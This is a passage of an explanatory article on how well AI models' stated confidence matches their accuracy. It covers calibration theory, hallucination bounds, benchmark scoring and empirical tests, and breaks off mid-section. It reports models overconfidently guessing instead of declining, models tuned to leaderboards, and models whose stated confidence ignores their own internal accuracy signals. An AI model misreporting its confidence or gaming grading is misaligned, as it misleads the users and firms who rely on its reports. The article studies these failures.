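3. The game has a finite number of days and choices, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If the forecaster can do well against each strategy when it is known, there is also one randomized strategy that does as well against all of them.

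With N allowed values, N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. Calibration error here is the same weighted average of gaps as in ECE. So 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 0.10, and 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily forecasts, are enough for 0.05. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other researchers have since found explicit ones.

A forecaster of this kind needs no knowledge of meteorology, because the method uses only past forecasts and whether it rained. It would also work for legal answers or horse races, so calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. A buyer who sees an ECE near zero still needs to ask about discrimination.

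But the method needs to learn the outcome after every forecast. In effect, a complete, timely record of outcomes replaces knowledge of the subject. The record can also improve a forecaster who knows the subject. Hart mentions a result that he and Foster call "calibeating", which guarantees a Brier score better than another forecaster's by that forecaster's calibration error. In Murphy's terms, it removes the reliability part of the score without losing resolution.

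The guarantee covers all the days together, so it can fail on a subset of them. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) gives a way to generate sequences that, with probability close to one, contain a subsequence on which a whole class of computable randomized forecasters is miscalibrated. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) notes that some deterministic forecasters meet a weaker standard, smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts much as smooth ECE does. Smooth calibration is probably good enough for most users of confidence scores, because they don't care about the difference between 0.79 and 0.80.

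### Groups, single questions and sets of answers

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration to protect against discrimination in predictions about, for example, loans and cancer. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group on a list. The paper proved that, for any list of large groups, some predictor is calibrated within each group to a chosen tolerance. This predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

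The 1,000 answers in arithmetic and law, all scored 80%, show why this is possible. Their Brier score is 0.160. Raising the arithmetic scores to 95% lowers it to 0.149, and then cutting the legal scores to 65% lowers it to 0.138. If groups overlap, as legal questions and questions in German do, correcting one may disturb another, so the operator may have to correct the same group several times. But each correction lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap, multiplied by the share of answers affected. If the operator corrects only gaps of at least 5 points that affect at least 1% of the answers, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000025. The score starts at 0.160 and can't fall below zero, so the process must end within 6,400 corrections.

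This argument assumes that the operator knows the accuracy in each group. In practice the operator can only estimate it from a sample, and correcting a group of 25 answers may do little more than fit the scores to chance variation. This is one reason to restrict the list to large groups.

If each question is its own group, no amount of data can guarantee calibration without further assumptions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 different questions and gets 800 right, with no visible pattern. It may have had an 80% chance on every question, or it may have been certain to get those 800 right and the other 200 wrong. Because each question appears only once, the record would look the same in both cases, but the correct score for each question would be 0.8 in the first case and either 0 or 1 in the second. More data doesn't help, because every new question is also untested. Any estimator that predicts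 the accuracy of a new answer from past ones therefore has to assume something, for example that the model is about equally accurate on similar questions.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee from a finite sample, but the guarantee applies to a set of answers rather than a single answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and an operator wants sets of options that contain the right answer at least 80% of the time.

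1. The operator takes 99 questions with known answers and notes the probability that the model gave to each right answer.
2. The operator sorts these 99 numbers from highest to lowest and takes the 80th as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, the operator returns every option whose probability is at least the cutoff.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of reaching the cutoff. This holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. The proof assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, so it no longer applies if users start asking about something else. It also requires a list of candidate answers, which open-ended questions don't have.

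The 80% target is for the share of sets that contain the right answer, but it is easily misread as confidence in one answer. Suppose the operator answers 100 questions, returning a single option for 60 and all four options for the other 40, and 42 of the single options are right. Then 82 of the 100 sets contain the right answer, which meets the target. But the single options are right only 70% of the time, and the user learns nothing from the sets of four. Like ordinary calibration, the guarantee is also an average over subjects, so it may not hold within each one.

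### Why a base model produces false statements

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before the post-training that turns it into an assistant. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated base model must generate plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, at a certain rate.

Calibration here concerns how often the model generates a statement, rather than a confidence score attached to an answer. If statements are grouped by the probability that the model generates them, the model is calibrated when each group makes up the same share of real text as of the model's output.

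The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. By the Good-Turing estimate, the share of future reports that will be new, meaning missing from the training data, is roughly the share of reports in the data that appear exactly once. If half the lunch reports appear exactly once, about half of future ones will be new, and a calibrated model has to generate new lunch reports about that often. It cannot tell the true ones from a far larger number of equally plausible false ones, so nearly all of its new reports are false.

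In its simplest form, the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent and free of errors, that each contains at most one fact, and that the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. They also leave out prompts, so the model simply generates text. They argue that real conditions would mostly make hallucination worse.

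The term containing 300 can weaken the bound a lot. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound is then above zero only if more than 82% of the facts appear only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". This version replaces the term with 2/364, or about 0.005. With a billion training examples, of which 20% are facts that appear only once, the error rate must be at least 19% minus the miscalibration.

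Neither proof applies to facts that follow from a rule, such as sums, or explains errors about facts that the data repeat often. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear in many places, so invented references probably have another cause. The formula also does not predict the rate for a particular model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) looked for precise coefficients in experiments, but the coefficients varied so much between models and data sets that the paper relied only on the general relationship. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of the bound, which makes weaker assumptions about the unseen facts, becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough.

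A system can have calibrated confidence and give only true answers, because it can decline to answer, though the title of the 2023 paper could suggest otherwise. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never states a falsehood. Its output is very different from ordinary text, which makes it miscalibrated in the sense of the theorem. But it could attach a score of 100% to every answer it gives and be right every time, which is perfect calibration in the ordinary sense.

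### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while declining scores zero, so a model never improves its expected score by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong.

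Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer costs 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right expects 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points from answering, and one with a 70% chance expects 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. At exactly 80% the expected score is zero, so answering pays only above that level. A firm can use the same formula in reverse to set its own threshold. If accepting a wrong invoice costs four times what accepting a right one saves, the firm breaks even at 80%.

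Like the Brier score, the rule shows what to do with a known probability, but a model may estimate that probability poorly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rules stated. They offered partial credit for declining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, as they should. But at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have done better by declining every question.

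The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score. It can't show whether benchmark grading is what keeps hallucinations common, because that depends on how much developers' pursuit of high scores has shaped their models. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that its three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is and don't account for answers such as biographies, which may contain many claims, only some of them false.

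A single threshold also tests only one point on the confidence scale. An evaluator could instead average the score over every threshold t from 0 to 1, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining. If the model has confidence q and answers whenever q is above t, its average score is 1 − (1 − q)²/2 when its answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 when it is wrong. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is one point for a right answer minus the Brier loss, so averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds creates the same incentive as the Brier score.

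### When agreement between answers is calibrated

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one of these answers would have looked confident on its own, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when this kind of agreement gives a calibrated score. Another language model groups the repeated answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and the score is the share of answers in the largest group. The model being tested is semantically calibrated if, among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

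Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training base models to predict text can make them calibrated, even though nobody trains them for calibration. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict text better if it gave slightly less probability to every wording of that answer. Training should already have made this simple improvement, because it rewards better prediction. But a model writes one token at a time. To adjust from the first token, it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up giving each answer, though not information about which answer is right.

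This suggests that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence. It doesn't apply to models that reason at length first, because their answers may depend on reasoning they haven't yet produced. It also doesn't apply to assistants post-trained with reinforcement learning, which optimizes something other than text prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Only the base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated.

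The paper fully proves only one link in the argument, that semantic calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind available. It assumes that training finds the easy improvements, and it only partly proves that assumption and the claim about internal estimates. The theory also requires the test questions to resemble a reasonable share of the training text. It gives most people no assurance about the scores they see, because they use post-trained assistants, many of which reason before they answer.

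## Tests of the confidence that current models state

None of these proofs covers the confidence scores that post-trained assistants give, so researchers have to test those scores on questions with known answers. The same model can look almost calibrated on one set of questions and badly overconfident on another.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They preregistered the study, which means they committed to a plan of analysis in advance. This is a useful precaution because the choice of measure can decide which method comes out best.

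The researchers used six sets of questions. Four were ordinary tests with answer options: true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading comprehension from the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the law school equivalent). For the multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability to every option, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as its answer. In the fifth set, HaluEval, the model rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were false. The sixth set, LifeEval, was new.

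Across all the questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Their stated confidence was still informative, because accuracy rose with it.

Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on how hard the questions were. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where their average accuracy was 58.6%, and on the supplied answers in HaluEval. All but the smallest model were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where the models did very well. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had reported the same hard-easy effect in people in 1977.

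Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical. Any judge whose confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy would show the effect, even without vanity or a wish to impress.

The researchers kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response. This left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, and those 86 may not be typical. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with something like "maybe" instead of choosing an answer, although a user might well prefer such a response to a confident guess.

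### Predicting ages at death

Comparing logic puzzles with science trivia can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because they differ in many other ways. LifeEval uses the same kind of question throughout and varies only the difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

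The correct probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from g − r to g + r.

Here S_i is the probability that someone who has reached the starting age survives to age i, and q_i is the probability that a person aged i dies before the next birthday. With a margin of one year, the sum covers only three ages, so even the best guess will usually be wrong. For a man aged 80, a margin of 20 years covers nearly every possible age at death.

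In this test, each answer has a known probability to compare with its score, whereas almost every other test can only compare scores with outcomes over many answers.

On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but much less than the true probability did.

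| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
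| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Average of 6 chat models | | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The slope in the last column shows how fast overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. It is 0 for a model whose confidence falls at the same rate as its accuracy, and about 1 for a model whose confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 1.00, stated about 80% confidence on average and showed no overall tendency to go lower when the margin shrank from twenty years to one.

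The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far better calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration.

The difference between the reasoning and chat models can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because age, size and training could each account for part of it. All five reasoning models date from 2025, and all but one of the chat models date from 2024. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a slope close to the reasoning models' average. The chat group also includes the smallest models, and the prompt asked both groups to think step by step.

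LifeEval is also unusual because the difficulty is visible in the question, since a narrower margin makes success less likely. A legal question with a hidden trap may look exactly like an easy one. Good calibration on LifeEval therefore shows that a model can turn visible difficulty into a probability, but not that it can recognise a trap.

### Frontier models from 2026

Newer models took part in ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

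- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- **Mathematics** with several steps, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable questions**, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

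Fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess among four options. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table shows some of the results. The fourth column, added here for comparison, gives the Brier score each participant would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

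| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
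| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence improved on assuming the average accuracy for every answer by more than either model's did. A user of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 would have done about as well by ignoring the stated confidence and assuming the average accuracy, and a user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better that way. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

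ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. This sounds damning, but the baseline is harsh on models of middling accuracy, because outcomes are hardest to predict when about half the answers are right. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, just worse than the random guesser, although a constant at its own accuracy would have scored 0.220. Its confidence was therefore still useful.

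Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 (69.0% against 70.8%) but had a better Brier score (0.145 against 0.183), so the improvement must have come from its stated confidence. Newer models don't always do better, however, since Flash-Lite did worse than either of the older Gemini models.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but they were right far more often than that. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, and the models tended to choose those without adjusting their confidence.

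Small differences in the ranking mean little, because with 200 questions an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Asking the same questions three times doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A single volunteer also can't represent people in general. When a model declined to answer, the researchers gave it a random answer at 25% confidence. Refusals often happened because a model took a word-lookup question as a request for copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, declined 18.7% of the time, so part of its score reflects the rule for refusals.

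### Small models and the effect of the prompt

Many firms run small open models on their own computers to save money or protect privacy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested such models, with one to eight billion parameters, on five benchmarks, using five versions of each prompt. Their main results on confidence cover five models.

On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, these five models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right on about 16% of the questions and stated roughly 94% confidence. The models' token probabilities were also too high, but by much less. When asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained heavily overconfident. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was usually about as well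 calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better.

With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score in less than 5% of its responses on three of the five benchmarks, though it usually gave one with other wordings. A firm that averages only the readable scores might not notice how many are missing.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that a marking error can look like a failure of the model. Their program read the first character of each response as the answer. This worked until they asked the models to reason first, because the responses then began with words like "Let" or "First". Measured accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 80% to 14%. When they changed only the marking, nearly all the lost accuracy came back. A calibrated model that gave 80% confidence on every question would have appeared 66 points overconfident under the faulty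 marking.

Token probabilities have a similar weakness, since they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters using five open models and four question sets. Each model gave its best guess and stated the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness verdicts fixed, and computed each answer's token probability in different contexts.

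The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token probability also ranked the answers differently after the full prompt, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so on average it discriminated better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the full prompt. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Even an instruction that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, had a large effect.

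This may be one reason that studies comparing stated confidence with token probability have reached conflicting conclusions. A firm that uses token probabilities should therefore read them in the same prompt that produces its answers and recheck its threshold whenever the prompt changes. Michael and colleagues encountered a related problem with models that reason in writing. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the token probability of repeating it is no longer a fair measure of confidence.

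Kim and Kang then tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer being rated. They supplied an answer and had the models write only the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave the correct answer just 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of these pairs, both answers got the same score, and in 22% the wrong answer got a higher one. But the models gave absurd answers, such as the correct answer to a different question, only 18% on average.

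Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. Replacing a correct but nonstandard form of a trivia answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11 points. Most of the models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But a firm that uses a small model to check another system's answers may catch nonsense and miss plausible errors.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

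Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI. Models state their confidence in each answer, and the leaderboard lists each model's calibration error beside its accuracy. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, so it is at least as large as an ECE computed with the same bins.

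When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. In August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. By autumn 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39.

If a model's confidence stays at 94%, its calibration error falls by a point for each point its accuracy rises, so a falling error doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less confident. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most about the calibration error, so the 2026 leader's average confidence could have been as high as 94%. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20, so its average confidence can't have been much above 67%. It was clearly better calibrated, which shows that current models can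 be far less overconfident on very hard questions. But it is an exception among the most accurate models. The others with accuracy above 30% and a reported error had errors of 38 to 57.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the leaderboard's figures for individual models as of February 2026. Two of those models were also tested on ConfidenceBench.

| Model | ECE on ConfidenceBench | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam | Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam |
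|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.069 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.086 | 45.9% | 50 points |

Both models were off by less than 9 points on one benchmark and by about 50 on the other. The two error measures aren't identical, and the prompts and settings differ, but such a large gap is most likely due to the questions.

The way questions were selected for Humanity's Last Exam makes overconfidence on it almost inevitable. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 or so that several leading models failed went on to human review. Even a calibrated model would look badly overconfident on a test of only questions it had got wrong, which is why Dawid required evaluators to select cases without knowing the outcomes. Models released later weren't used to select the questions, but many of the same questions probably mislead them too.

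Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a confident, correct answer can be marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly confirmed this and has since published a version that it updates with corrections.

A high calibration error on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't recognise when a question is too hard for it, but the model may still be well calibrated on ordinary questions.

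### Allowing a model to decline

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether models decline to give a diagnosis when they should, which in radiology means passing the case to a specialist. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each diagnosis came with a confidence level from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" was an allowed answer.

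A right diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over.

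Open models and models built for medicine did much worse. They tried to diagnose almost every case and were often wrong, usually with considerable confidence. The research team said that several models would have scored much higher just by declining to give a diagnosis more often.

This scoring rule doesn't reward calibration at every level. Suppose a diagnosis has probability p of being right, and the model stakes w points on it. If a wrong diagnosis always costs as much as a right one earns, the expected score is

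wp − w(1 − p) = w(2p − 1).

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, and it grows with w. A model with a 55% chance of being right would therefore do best by claiming the highest confidence. The rule gives a model good reason to decline when a diagnosis is more likely wrong than right, but no reason to distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a 90% chance. The levels from 0 to 4 also have no stated probabilities, so nobody can say how often a diagnosis at level 3 should be right.

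*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark as a collection of complex cases, which are not typical of a radiologist's daily work. Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed 51% of them correctly, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The best model diagnosed only about 30% correctly when the benchmark appeared two months earlier, so a threshold chosen for one model could be badly out of date for its successor.

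### Agents and long tasks

An agent carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. The useful confidence score is the probability that it will complete the whole task. The agent should ideally state it before starting, when a person can still decide to do the work instead.

Small errors in confidence can compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any failure ruins it, and the steps succeed or fail independently. An agent that gives each step a 98% chance of success would expect to complete the task 67% of the time. If the true chance per step is 95%, it would complete the task only 36% of the time, so being 3 points overconfident about each step would make it 31 points overconfident about the task. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which improves their chance of success but also makes it harder to calculate from the individual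 steps.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* gives Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 99.1 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long software engineering tasks, and 17.9 on the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid remote work tasks. If both scores are success rates, an agent that predicted a 60% chance of success on every task would be underconfident by about 39 points on the first benchmark and overconfident by about 42 points on the second.

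These leaderboards record how often agents succeed, but the agents don't have to predict whether they will. One of the tests, HiL-Bench, does measure a related ability, noticing that necessary information is missing and asking for it. The best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. An agent could be good at this and still badly misjudge its overall chance of success, because missing information is only one reason it might fail.

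### Why a firm's own results may differ

Every benchmark needs questions whose answers can be established in advance. This favours short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and excludes much of what people use assistants for. For example, a summary of a new contract has no answer key, and it can be right in most respects but wrong in one that matters.

The mix of questions can also determine the result. In LifeEval, the models were about 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 11 points underconfident on the easiest. If about one-third of the questions had come from the hardest group and two-thirds from the easiest, the test would have shown almost no overall gap, with average confidence and accuracy both near 66%. The 9-point overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found over all their questions also depends on their mix, and a firm whose work is mostly easy for the model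 might find underconfidence.

Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this for the life tables and consider it even more likely for sets such as the science questions. A model that has memorised an answer may be right and confident, but this reveals little about how it handles new questions. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) adds that developers use benchmarks to tune their models for the leaderboard. A model can then improve on one test without improving as much elsewhere.

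Keeping the questions private, as ConfidenceBench does, reduces this problem but prevents outsiders from checking the questions and answers. A firm can instead test a model on a random sample of its own recent work. The sample reflects the mix of tasks the firm does, and if the work is newer than the model, the correct answers can't have been in the training data. But the sample doesn't come with an answer key, so the firm has to determine which of the model's answers were right.

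## Experiments on where a model's confidence comes from and whether training improves it

Tests with answer keys show how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, but not why. The model may contain no information about its own errors, or it may contain some that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. If that information exists, better training or a better way of extracting confidence from the model could make use of it. Otherwise, only an outside check will catch the errors.

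### Two early findings

In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. These probabilities were well calibrated on a range of tasks, and they improved when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

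OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the probabilities the base model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Post-training, which made the model a better assistant, made this match considerably worse.

Later studies confirm that post-training can worsen calibration, but not that it always does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one also trained to imitate example responses, and one with additional training on which of two responses people preferred. Only the version with preference training was badly miscalibrated, which fits their theory that calibration comes from training to predict text.

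*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions at recognising what a user wants. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. If tuning were equally likely to help or harm, there would still be a more than one-in-three chance of at least five pairs getting worse, so this result isn't evidence that tuning generally harms calibration.

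All three results concern the probabilities models assign to their answers, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* cites a 2023 finding that assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### Reading and changing confidence inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe to predict something from them, such as whether the model will answer correctly. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

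Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained one probe to predict the share of right answers. They also asked for a confidence rating without an answer and trained a second probe to predict it. In the Qwen model, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

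Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain information about their accuracy that isn't used in their stated confidence. The right angle is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. So they also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets, so accuracy and stated confidence were about as unrelated inside the model as they would be by chance.

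Miao and Ungar compared two directions in the model's activations, one from low to high confidence and the other from low to high accuracy. Their cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, written reasoning can't be the cause, because the prompt asked for the rating before the solution and they read the activations before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem may have been enough to cause the change.

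They then made the stated confidence follow the accuracy probe, a technique known as steering:

1. They asked for confidence in the same questions under eleven instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident, and computed the average difference in activations between high and low ratings.
2. They added multiples of this difference to the activations while the model wrote a rating. Mistral's average rating on a set of maths problems was normally 65%, and they could move it anywhere from 23% to 99%.
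3. For each new problem, they took the accuracy probe's estimate as a target and chose the multiple that usually produced that rating.

Steering reduced the ECE on the maths problems from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. These large improvements came from averaging 50 ratings per problem, which few firms would pay for. An operator with access to the probe could also report its estimate directly, without steering.

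The probe was trained on maths problems that had already been marked. It makes its estimate before the model starts to answer, so it may partly measure how hard a problem looks.

### Commitment or correctness

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects whether it will keep its answer. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested four models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four that reasoned first, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The first stage did not mention this choice.

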